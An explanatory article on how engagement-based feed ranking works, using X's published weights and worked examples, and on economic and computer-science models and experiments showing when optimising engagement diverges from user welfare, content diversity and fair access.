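# Engagement-optimised personalisation and its divergence from information diversity, cognitive well-being and fair access

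## How personalised ranking works and what it may fail to serve

Personalised ranking means choosing what each person sees online by predicting how they will respond to it. Social media feeds, video apps and advertising systems all work this way, partly because of the volume of content. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023) describes cutting roughly 500 million posts a day to the handful shown to each user. These systems mostly predict engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time, which companies treat as a sign of what a person wants. The main alternative is the chronological feed, which shows only posts from followed accounts, newest first.

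People disagree about how well engagement-based ranking serves users. A feed that predicts clicks accurately may show people things they are glad to find. It may also crowd out other subjects, keep people scrolling longer than they meant to, or show a job advertisement to one group but never to an equally qualified one.

### From thousands of posts to one feed

X, called Twitter until July 2023, is the easiest platform to examine. In March 2023 it became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Narayanan also wrote that most large platforms use the same kind of system, so the outline below probably applies to them too, though the numbers may differ.

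The system starts by gathering candidates. X, in its description of the January 2026 version, names two sources: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts by strangers that a retrieval model picks out of the whole platform. By August 2026 a few thousand candidates entered the process for each request, 50 survived the scoring and 35 reached the screen. Those figures come from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's AI-assisted reading of the code that X released that month. (The spare fifteen cover for posts that a later visibility check removes.)

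For each candidate, a model estimates the probability that this particular user will take each of a list of actions: like it, reply, repost it, follow the author, mute the author, report the post. The list has grown. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, counted ten kinds of engagement in Twitter's April 2023 system, and the August 2026 code has about sixty predictions. The model learns all of them from what users did in the past. The system then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

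score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability that this user takes it)

Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed. The user reacts or scrolls past, and the record of that response becomes training data for the next version of the model. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, depicts this as a loop from behaviour to data to algorithm to exposure and back to behaviour. Users cannot click on posts they were never shown, so the data reflect choices among posts that earlier versions of the system selected.

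X ranks posts mainly by the engagement sum, then adjusts the scores. In the August 2026 code, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and a third keeps 43.75 per cent. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75 per cent. A final step weighs each post's score against its similarity to other posts, so that near-copies of one popular post do not fill the screen. Some of the feed's variety therefore comes from rules that engineers added by hand and that apply after the engagement sum.

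### Two posts and one weight

The model learns the probabilities from data, but people at the company set the weights, and the weights alone can determine the order. In the list that Twitter published in 2023, which Social Media Today reproduced, a like counted 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. A reply that the post's author then engaged with counted 75. Opening the conversation under a post and staying there for two minutes counted 10, and watching half of a video counted 0.005.

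Suppose a user has two candidate posts, one a photograph of a neighbour's new puppy and the other a claim that people who cycle to work are selfish. The model gives the puppy photograph a 20 per cent chance of a like from this user and a 0.5 per cent chance of a reply. It gives the cycling post a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 3 per cent chance of a reply. These probabilities are invented, and the sum includes only likes and replies. A like has a weight of 0.5 throughout.

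| Rule | Puppy | Cyclists | On top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply counts 1 (hypothetical) | 0.105 | 0.050 | Puppy |
| Reply counts 13.5 (Twitter, 2023) | 0.168 | 0.425 | Cyclists |
| Reply counts 5 (X, August 2026) | 0.125 | 0.170 | Cyclists |
| As above, but a stranger wrote the cycling post (× 0.75) | 0.125 | 0.128 | Cyclists, just |
| As above, and the user and the neighbour follow each other (reply to the puppy counts 20) | 0.200 | 0.128 | Puppy |

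The order flips when the reply weight passes 3.2. The user and the model's predictions of what the user will do are the same in every row. The last row applies a bonus in the August 2026 code that raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts by people whom the user follows and who follow the user back.

The weights multiply forecasts of what a single viewer will do, not counts of what other people have already done, so a reply weight 27 times the like weight does not mean that one reply offsets 27 likes. When the August code came out, a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes, because the weights were −234 for a report and 0.5 for a like. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cites a long comment in the code that explains why this is a mistake. Rare actions also need large weights to have a noticeable effect on the score. On the puppy post, under the 2023 rule, replies still add less to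 the score (0.068) than likes do (0.1).

Still, a heavy reply weight favours posts that make people answer, and a furious reply gets the same weight as a grateful one. Replies were the most important signal in the 2023 formula, much as they were at Facebook, according to a former Facebook data scientist quoted in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, published by CSMaP, a New York University research centre on social media and politics. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study in which X's feed detected what users hate and showed them more of it. Ziv Epstein, one of the study's authors, attributed this to the differences between kinds of engagement.

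### What X's newest code shows

X has disclosed its ranking code intermittently. When the company published a new AI-based version in January 2026, Social Media Today pointed out that X had never updated the 2023 code, despite promising to do so. The August release also included the weights and made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026). X said it wanted people to be able to judge for themselves "whether the system is fair", in a statement quoted in Hutchinson's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026).

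Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* gives one user's reading of the latest release, which dates from early December 2026. A like now has a weight of 0.708, and the weight on a predicted "not interested" has gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, and the "not interested" penalty has fallen from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79, even though its larger absolute value looks like a crackdown on unwanted posts.

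X now has a label for posts that fish for replies. According to X, the system does not count predicted replies when it ranks a labelled post, evidently because X considers some replies poor evidence of what people want to see. Mick could not confirm that the rule is live because one switch is missing from the public code. If it is live and the cycling post gets the label, that post's August score drops from 0.170 to 0.020, and the puppy post outranks it under any reply weight.

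X is also moving towards signals that require no decision by the user. In 2023 Narayanan was pleased that the formula seemed to ignore how long a user pauses on a post while scrolling, because ranking by such signals favours "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking". The formula did count those two minutes inside a conversation, but only after a click. The August 2026 code adds 0.004 for each second of predicted viewing time, so 25 extra seconds add as much to a post's score as all the likes on the puppy. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, announced that the company was building models to better predict viewing time and whether users finish reading a post.

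When Twitter published its code in 2023, it withheld its trained models and data on grounds of privacy, which limits what anyone can learn from the release. In Narayanan's view, the data matter much more than the code, because two algorithms trained on the same behaviour will act more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data. Outsiders can see from the published weights what the company rewards, but they have to look at people's feeds to find out what those people end up seeing.

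### Why companies rank by engagement

Every session produces engagement data at no cost, including from the many users who would never fill in a survey. The data are available immediately, so a company can try a new ranking rule on Monday and have results by the weekend. Engagement is also closely tied to revenue, since people who stay longer see more advertisements.

Engagement is often a fair guide to interest. Somebody who watches forty cooking videos to the end probably likes cooking. In Twitter's own randomised tests, which Milli and colleagues cite, people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. We would expect this result whether the ranking served people well or was merely good at holding their attention.

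The companies know that some signals are misleading. YouTube moved from clicks to watch time in 2012 because viewers were clicking on videos and then abandoning them. Platforms also use signals other than engagement, such as survey answers. But watch time is still a proxy, a measurable quantity that a company optimises in place of the goal that matters, and finding a better proxy does not settle what that goal is.

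### Two gaps

Revealed preference is economists' term for what a person seems to want, judging by their behaviour, while stated preference is what they say they want when asked. Engagement-based ranking uses revealed preference, and its critics often appeal to stated preference. Neither is the same as user welfare (called utility in mathematical models), which is how well off someone is by their own considered judgement. People click on things they regret, and they also tell surveys they want more of things they never read, such as long articles about municipal finance.

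Lerman gives a reason to expect a gap between engagement and the user's own welfare. She argues that quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent than considered ones, which makes them easier to predict, so a system that depends on predicting behaviour will learn them best. She presents no new data. The argument also faces an objection, which Milli and colleagues set out. If an audit finds that a ranked feed is angrier than a chronological one, the user may simply prefer the angrier posts from accounts he follows and have no tool for picking them out himself. The algorithm would then be giving him what he would have chosen. Behaviour alone can't show whether this is the case, so Milli and colleagues asked people about individual posts.

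Even a feed that serves its user's welfare can harm other people. A man might, on full reflection, value a feed that constantly mocks the other political party, and his neighbours might still have to live with the result. If an advertising system shows a job mostly to men because men click on such advertisements more, the men who see it have no complaint. A woman who would have applied has grounds for one but never learns of them. Asking users what they value does not help her. It may not do much for political variety either. When Milli and colleagues built feeds from posts that users said they valued, anger and hostility fell, but posts that agreed with the user's existing views may have become more common.

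Three outcomes recur in research on these gaps. One is *information diversity*, the variety of topics, sources or viewpoints that a person or a whole population is exposed to. Individual diversity can be high while collective diversity is low, as when everyone reads the same ten newspapers. The reverse happens when each person follows a single, different hobby.

*Cognitive well-being* here covers mood, sustained attention and control over one's own use. Researchers have to measure these separately, since a person can be in a good mood and still be unable to put the phone down. Any harm falls mostly on the user, so this outcome belongs mainly to the gap between engagement and welfare.

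*Fair access* means that comparable people see comparable opportunities and comparable creators get comparable exposure. When access is unfair, the losses fall mostly on people other than the user viewing the feed. X's code contains examples of ranking rules that treat creators differently. The 2023 version multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, though Narayanan warned that nobody outside the company could work out how many extra readers this brought. The August 2026 version can lift a little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place in a feed.

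Political researchers also measure affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and their warmth towards the other. Survey respondents commonly rate both from 0 to 100. Someone who gives her own party 70 and the other party 20 has a gap of 50, regardless of her views on policy.

### Compared with what, and by how much

Any claim that an algorithm "amplifies" something needs a stated baseline, because amplification is the extra exposure an item gets compared with what an alternative would have given it. The usual baseline is the chronological feed, which is convenient because users can often switch to it. But it isn't neutral, because it favours accounts that post all day. It also leaves out accounts the user doesn't follow, so comparing it with a ranked feed mixes the effects of changing the order of posts and changing the set of authors.

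Comparing people who use a ranked feed with people who have switched it off is also unreliable, because the two groups probably differed to begin with. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by assigning people to one feed or the other at random. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, so any later difference beyond what chance would produce must come from the feed. However, a small experiment cannot easily capture effects that work through other people. If creators write angrier posts because the ranking rewards them, those posts appear in both groups' feeds.

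Studies measure different things in different units, so researchers often report an effect in standard deviations (SD), as a fraction of the ordinary spread of the outcome:

SD effect = (average with the change − average without it) ÷ standard deviation of the outcome

If the warmth gap between parties has a standard deviation (SD) of, say, 25 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 2.5 points. For an outcome with a bell-shaped spread, an effect of 0.24 SD moves the average case from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Milli and colleagues found an effect of 0.24 SD for hostility towards political opponents when they compared posts from Twitter's ranked feed with posts from the chronological one, using the standard deviation within the chronological feed. The ratings were of posts, so the effect describes how hostile the feed looks, which is different from how hostile its readers become.

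## Mathematical models of when more engagement means less welfare

A company can record how long people stay on its app, but not whether they are glad they stayed. Several groups of economists and computer scientists have therefore built small mathematical models of a user, in which engagement and utility are both calculated from a few stated quantities. These models make it possible to work out when a change that raises engagement helps the user and when it harms them.

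### A user in two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed the refill.

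In their model the company, like the host, means well. It wants to maximise users' happiness and goes wrong only because it infers what people want from what they do. Giving up advertising would therefore not solve the problem. A volunteer who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank a feed by the user's past activity would have the same problem.

The user in the model sees one item after another and has two "selves". The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. The time spent on an item would have been worth W elsewhere. The impulsive self responds only to the item in front of it. With probability p, the item is tempting enough that the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content and q its "span".

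A session then has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is interested and the user would carry on even without the impulse, so the impulse makes no difference. If the chance of losing interest after each item is 1 − q, this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average (a one-in-five chance gives five items). Each item brings a net gain of v − W.

Once interest has gone, the user would like to leave but can do so only when the impulse lapses. The chance of at least one extra item is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p) extra items on average. Each brings nothing and costs W. Writing S for utility, T for session length and E for the average:

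E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, foreseeing both phases. If E[S] would be negative, the user doesn't open it, and utility and session length are both zero.

With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the table shows the effect of making the content more moreish, first with the value of each item fixed and then with the value rising alongside p.

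| p | Items per session, if the user comes | Utility if v stays at 2 | Utility if v = 2 + p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 14 | User stays away | 0.5 |

With v fixed, a company that keeps trying more moreish content sees sessions double from 5 items to 10, while the user's utility falls from 5 to 0. Just past p = 5/6, the user quits. The company gets no warning from session lengths, which rise until the user leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only p varies, the content that maximises engagement leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. This is because, as long as the user still gains something from coming, the company can make sessions slightly longer by making the content slightly more moreish.

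A company cannot tell this apart from a real improvement using session data. Suppose the average session grows from 5 items to 9. The cause may be that p has gone from 0 to 0.8, in which case utility has dropped from 5 to 1. Or the content may hold the reflective self's interest for longer, with q up from 0.8 to 8/9 and p still at 0, in which case utility has risen from 5 to 9. A randomised test of the two versions would give the same result either way. The formula for T also doesn't contain v, so doubling the value of every item would not lengthen existing users' sessions, and a company that looked only at session length would have no reason to make the improvement.

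The last column of the table is probably closer to most people's experience, since things that are hard to put down are often also more enjoyable. Utility and engagement rise together at first whenever the value gained per unit of p exceeds W(1 − q), which is 0.2 here. In this column, both rise until p is about 0.55, where utility peaks at 6.5. After that, sessions keep growing while utility falls, and the user quits at about p = 0.905, when the average session has reached 14.5 items. A company could run many experiments in which engagement and satisfaction both went up, conclude that engagement was a good measure, and then raise p past the point where utility peaks.

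### When engagement is a safe guide

Kleinberg and colleagues also work out when a company can safely maximise engagement. They prove that if the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it must either be more moreish than the best content or have a longer span and a lower value. The second case requires no lapse of self-control. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose p = 0 and W = 1. Concise videos with v = 3 and q = 0.5 give sessions of two items and a utility of 4. Padded videos with v = 1.4 and q = 0.8 give sessions of five items and a utility of 2, so a company that maximises session length will choose the padded ones.

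If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, the user loses little. Let α be the highest p of any available content, and suppose every v lies within β of some typical value v₀. Then maximising engagement costs the user at most

2β × (session length with the best content) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

When α and β are both 0.05, v₀ = 2 and the best session is five items long, the loss is at most 0.6 out of a utility of about 5.

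A company could survey users after each session to find out which kind of platform it runs, but comparing the scores of long and short sessions would reveal a problem much too late. In the worked example with v = 2 and p = 0.5, longer sessions have higher utility on average, because a long session usually means that the reflective self stayed interested. The user is still worse off than at p = 0. At p = 0.8, average utility is the same for sessions of every length. Longer sessions score worse only when p is above 0.8, and by then the user has lost four fifths of the benefit. It would be better to check whether *changes* that raise engagement raise or lower the survey scores, as Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest.

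The number of users is also informative, because people differ in what else they could be doing. In the example, someone whose time is worth 1.5 per item leaves once p passes 0.625, while someone whose time is worth 1 stays until p passes 0.833. Longer sessions among fewer users are therefore a bad sign. It is also a bad sign if many users leave as soon as they see a break reminder, because users who are still interested will scroll past it, while those there only on impulse get a chance to leave.

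### Doubts about the two selves

The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones, so items seen after that self has lost interest add nothing to welfare by definition, even if the user enjoys them. Someone who thinks an evening spent this way is a good one, and that regretting it the next morning is only guilt, can reject this assumption and therefore the claim that the user is worse off.

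Kleinberg and colleagues may also be too optimistic about users. Utility never falls below zero in their model, because users predict their own behaviour correctly and stay away when a visit would harm them. A user who believed that p was 0.5 when it was 0.9 would expect to gain 4 from each visit but would lose 4 instead, and might keep making that mistake for a long time.

Two simplifications matter less, or at least less obviously. Interest ends suddenly in the basic model, but Kleinberg and colleagues obtain similar behaviour when it fades gradually. They also leave out habit, so yesterday's scrolling has no effect on today's, though they acknowledge that habit may play a major role in overuse.

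The later paper *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user who can influence what the algorithm recommends. Her reflective self decides whether to engage with each recommendation, and her impulsive self decides for how long. If she looks far enough ahead, she can choose what to engage with partly for its effect on later recommendations. Steering the algorithm this way is worth the effort only if she cares enough about future sessions.

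### Popular items and niche items

Even users with perfect self-control can lose out, because a click shows that someone chose an item but not how much they valued it. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models this problem. On each visit the platform shows two items, and the user picks one or neither. A popular item has the same average value V for everyone. A niche item is worth −1 to most people, but a small fraction f of users value it at (1 − f)/f, so its average value over all users is zero. If f is 1 per cent, for example, those users value it at 99. Picking neither item is also worth zero. A random disturbance is added to every value on every visit, so people sometimes pick an item they would usually pass over.

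Besbes and colleagues use a standard formula for such choices. If the two items on offer have average values a and b, then

chance that the user picks one of them = (eᵃ + eᵇ)/(1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)

average utility of the visit = ln(1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)

Engagement in this model is the chance that the user picks something. With V = 1, two popular items give an engagement of 84.5 per cent and a utility of 1.86. Replacing one of them with a niche item lowers these figures to 75.5 per cent and 1.41 for an ordinary user, but raises them to almost 100 per cent and about 99 for a niche lover.

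So showing the niche item lowers engagement by 9 percentage points with nearly everybody and raises it by 15.5 points with the few who love it. The gain can't be larger because the probability of picking something can't exceed 100%, so engagement does not reflect most of the niche lover's enjoyment. Besbes and colleagues prove that if niche lovers are rare enough, never showing anyone a niche item maximises engagement.

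The share of niche lovers needed to make trying out a niche item worthwhile depends on how far ahead the company plans. In the model, this is set by a discount factor, the weight that each visit gets relative to the one before. A factor of 0.99 amounts to planning over roughly 100 visits. At that factor, trying out a niche item cannot be worthwhile for the company if fewer than about 0.6 per cent of users are niche lovers, even if one trial revealed each user's taste perfectly.

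Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that explores by starting every user with one popular and one niche item. The policy then updates its estimate of the chance that the user is a niche lover. If the estimate falls below its starting point, the policy switches permanently to popular items. When niche lovers are very rare, it switches about 91 per cent of ordinary users after a single visit. At a discount factor of 0.99, exploring lowers engagement by 0.12 per cent and raises utility by 53.4 per cent.

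The loss of engagement is tiny because almost all of it comes at the start and the model spreads it over many later visits. A company that cared only about the current visit would record a loss of 10.6 per cent. A very short experiment would show roughly the same loss, so a manager who decides on early results would probably scrap the exploring policy.

The 53.4 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumption that the value each niche lover gets grows without limit as niche lovers become rarer. Together they therefore always add about 1 unit of utility per visit, averaged over all users. Compared with the 1.86 that popular items provide, this is a gain of 54 per cent, less a small loss from exploring. The whole gain goes to a vanishingly small group, and everybody else loses slightly. If instead one user in a hundred loved niche items and valued them at 5, the average gain would be less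 than 2 per cent. The calculation also assumes that utility can be added up across people, so that one person's very large gain can outweigh slight losses to thousands.

The narrow definition of engagement also matters. A user with niche tastes who has found her favourite thing might watch for longer, come back more often or keep paying for a subscription. A company that counted any of these as engagement would have some reason to look for users like her.

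Besbes and colleagues use simulations to relax other assumptions. Their main result assumes that the company knows V and the distribution of tastes for niche items. In the simulations it knows neither, and tastes vary smoothly instead of taking two values. The company shows each user a mixture of items for a fixed number of visits, then shows more of whichever kind the user picked more often. Engagement and utility still conflict when few enough people like niche items, and a company that plans far ahead can still increase utility a lot by giving up a little engagement.

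An experiment on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers partially tests whether a real system neglects niche items (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*). The researchers all worked for Netflix at the time. For 60 days in early 2025, one group kept a frozen version of the recommender while the other received every improvement. The improvements increased total viewing and moved it from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles, but had minimal effects on the most niche titles.

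Aridor and colleagues favour a shortage of data as the explanation. When the system has too little data on who would like a title, it recommends hits instead, and better algorithms can manage with less data. If that is right, a company that pursues engagement has good reason to stop neglecting moderately popular titles, and for those titles engagement doesn't conflict with variety. The result for the most niche titles is harder to interpret. Perhaps too few people watch them to provide enough data, or perhaps, as in the model of Besbes and colleagues, there is too little engagement to gain by trying.

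More viewing does not prove more welfare either. Aridor and colleagues point out that better recommendations also draw in people who would otherwise have watched nothing, and who may only just prefer watching to not watching. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), another analysis of Netflix data, measures the engagement that recommendations generate but makes no precise claims about consumer welfare, because the possible mechanisms behind that engagement have different welfare implications.

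### Objectives that leave something out

An engagement formula can miss things such as impulse and strength of feeling. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when a system maximises any proxy that omits something of value. They describe the world as a list of attributes, where more of each is better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The proxy rewards some attributes and ignores the rest.

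One of their examples is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and it includes revenue because it is the designer's utility. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the example requires the squares of the four values to add up to no more than 100. The company includes only revenue and engagement quality in its formula, because diversity is hard to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

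Suppose the feed starts out roughly chronological, with invented starting values of 3 each for revenue and engagement quality and 6 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 18. Optimisation may well raise the total at first, perhaps to its maximum of 20, with each attribute at 5. But revenue and engagement quality can still rise if diversity and well-being fall, and nothing in the formula prevents this. The process ends with the first two at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, which reduces the total to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot a similar rise and fall, and they find that utility ends below its starting level whichever two attributes the company rewards.

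They prove that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

This need not be disastrous, since the minimum may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which maximising the proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level. The first is *compactness*, which means that, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it all lie within a bounded region. Moving far enough in any direction therefore leads to a state that is infeasible or falls below that level. The second is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.

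A cost function from Neth's forthcoming philosophy paper, *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows how more engagement can mean less welfare. Utility is the sum of two attributes, x and y, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20. The system maximises only x. If y cannot go below 0, x and utility both reach 4.25. If y can fall to −10, x rises only to 4.32, but utility drops to −5.7. The system gives up 10 units of y to gain 0.07 units of x, the attribute it measures, because its objective does not include y.

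### Criticism of the theorem

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. On its own it is too weak, because it does not imply that maximising the proxy does any harm. For example, the four-attribute feed could start in a poor state, with revenue and engagement quality at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 5 each, for a total of 12. Maximising the proxy still brings the total to 14.1, which is now an improvement. Diversity and well-being fall to zero, but they cannot fall any further, and the feed was wasting resources to begin with.

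Neth argues that compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Most people would accept that there is a limit to how bad a feed can be, and a proxy can still do harm within that limit.

Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if the best achievable state keeps at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then cannot lead to the best state. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than they are now. The highest possible total with diversity at zero is 17.3, so the feed that started at 18 satisfies Actual Balance and the feed that started at 12 does not. Much therefore depends on how good the feed was before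 optimisation, and people who disagree about engagement-based ranking often disagree about this.

One public review at NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, also objected to additive separability, calling it "an incredibly strong assumption". In a feed, this assumption would mean that the value of diversity does not depend on how good the items are, which is hard to believe. In the final version, separability is part of a method for checking compactness, but the main theorem does not need it, which weakens the objection. NeurIPS's published summary of the reviews recorded further concerns about whether the results apply to real settings.

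Engagement also fits the theorem awkwardly because a like is a sign of something valuable but has little value itself, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxies are made up of things that matter. Neth shows that the result about omitted attributes falling to their minimum still holds when the proxy is only a sign of value. However, all the proofs describe where a process ends if it maximises one fixed objective indefinitely, not how long it takes to get there. X changed its weights between August and December 2026, so no single formula was maximised for long.

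Changing the formula is one of the remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse. Utility rises if a company keeps switching its proxy to whichever attributes matter most at the time, and the system doesn't waste resources or move too fast. Another remedy is to forbid the system from changing anything the proxy omits. Neth objects that both remedies require information about attributes the company left out because it could not measure them. He suggests stopping whenever things start to get worse, which requires knowing only the direction of change, though he concedes that even this is often hard to tell.

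X cuts the score of a second post by the same author, which is a rough example of protecting something that the engagement sum leaves out. This rule is feasible because a computer can count authors, but nobody has a comparable measure of whether users are sleeping properly.

### What the models leave to measurement

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people keep coming back to a platform until the benefit reaches zero. Continued use therefore shows at most that users expect to gain something, not that they gain more than they would from a less engaging feed. This answers the argument, sometimes made by defenders of engagement-based ranking, that people would not keep coming back if a platform were bad for them. The model also contradicts the view of critics who treat long sessions as harmful in themselves, since a feed full of interesting things produces long sessions too.

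None of this work estimates how moreish a real feed is, how many users have tastes that the platform has never discovered, or how far diversity can fall before people notice. The models use numbers chosen to illustrate the mechanisms. Lerman's argument about quick, emotional reactions suggests a high p in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, but it is not a measurement. The models also hold the supply of content fixed, although creators respond to whatever the ranking rewards. In all of them, the company cannot observe the user's own utility, but researchers can at least approximate it by asking people about the posts they were shown.

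## How ranking changes what users do and what creators make

A snapshot of someone's feed doesn't show two feedback loops. In the first, the system trains on the user's responses and shows more of whatever they reacted to, and their tastes may change in the process. In the second, creators notice which posts reach many people and make more like them, which can change the feeds even of people who never react to anything.

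### When responses become training data

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) models a user whose tastes drift towards what the system recommends. Three of the four authors worked at Facebook. The modelled recommender describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers, and combines the two lists into a score, s. It converts the score into a predicted chance, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), that the user will like the item, and shows high-scoring items more often. When users respond differently from the prediction, it adjusts their lists.

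The crucial assumption is that users like items with positive scores a little more than the system predicts, as if seeing such things had strengthened the taste. They like items with negative scores a little less than predicted. For positive scores,

true chance of a like = σ(s) + γ × (1 − σ(s)) × 2.33 × s × e^(−s²)

where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how impressionable the user is. With γ = 0.5 and a score of 0.5, the system predicts a 62 per cent chance of a like, but the true chance is 79 per cent. The system receives more likes than it expected and raises the score. By the time its prediction reaches 79 per cent, the true chance is 85 per cent.

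Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items are varied enough, this process has an equilibrium only where the system has no information about the user's tastes, so any initial estimate, however slight, starts the drift. In their simulations, users end up almost certain to like some items and almost certain to dislike the rest. Even when problematic content made up only 0.1 to 1 per cent of the items, its share of recommendations to interested users kept rising in every case, and ordinary items that resembled it helped lead users to it.

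The proof depends heavily on the assumption about drift. In the model, a user's taste depends only on the system's estimate of it, so the taste would come to match even a wrong first estimate. Real users, however, get bored and bring tastes they acquired elsewhere.

Facebook's experiment tested a remedy for drift, not whether drift occurs. Kalimeris and colleagues identified users for whom more than a quarter of the videos seen in a week probably contained borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. For 37,000 of these users, the system multiplied the ranking scores of such videos by 0.1 for three weeks, while another 37,000 kept the usual ranking. The first group saw progressively less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 per cent. The usual ranking had evidently shown them more borderline videos than was good even for engagement. Drift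 could explain this, but the system could also have overestimated how much these users liked such videos, without their tastes having changed.

A feed can also drift while the user's tastes stay the same. This may have happened in the study of X that 404 Media reported. According to Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, the researchers suspect that users caused the drift by replying to posts they disliked. The system gets better at finding posts that users will answer, even though they don't come to like them. Some effects also last after users switch an algorithm off, because they keep following accounts it introduced them to.

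Other people's reactions also affect what a user sees. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) combines a model with an experiment on human participants. When the ranking gave more weight to engagement and personalisation, content consumed by people with extreme views became more popular. Less extreme users then saw it more often and consumed more of it. The study measured consumption, not changes in attitudes.

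### A sleep reminder that kept people up

The experiment in Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, suggests that a very small change to a real recommender can have a lasting effect on what it learns. One of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record clips, mostly under 30 seconds, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from this group and 100,000 from the rest.

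About 18 per cent of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. During the campaign, the treated group as a whole spent 14.75 per cent more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18 per cent more time overall. The increase in total use was just under 1 per cent for the next six weeks and then faded. Late-night use was still 6.9 per cent higher in the first week after the campaign and 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth.

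Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93 per cent among people who received a clip because of the boost. This increase is measured against the average user's late-night use, and that average includes the third or so of users who never opened the app at night that week. The increase was probably much smaller relative to the recipients' own usual late-night use.

Luo and colleagues think the platform had shown some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The clips supplied the missing data, and the system then changed its recommendations. The same problem arises in Besbes and colleagues' model of niche items, but in Luo and colleagues' study the platform explored users' tastes by accident.

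The main alternative is that the clips changed the users, either by persuading them that late-night viewing was fun or by advertising celebrity videos. Persuasion would probably have faded soon after the boost ended. Advertising can last longer, so Luo and colleagues separated the system's choices from the users' choices:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that the user plays

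The researchers then compared 38 categories of video. The more often a category had appeared alongside celebrity entertainment in people's feeds before the campaign, the more its share of recommendations grew. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share for games rose by 3.9 per cent, while the shares for books and current affairs fell by 2.4 per cent and 1.3 per cent. Users also played a larger share of the recommended videos in nearly every category, but this increase had no significant relationship with how often the category had appeared alongside celebrity entertainment. If the clips had mainly advertised celebrities, the increase should have been larger in the categories that had appeared alongside it most often.

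Time spent on live streams, which the short-video recommender does not rank, did not change, which suggests that the clips did not simply make people fonder of the app in general. The clips also made up no more than one of the roughly 400 videos that a typical user receives in a day.

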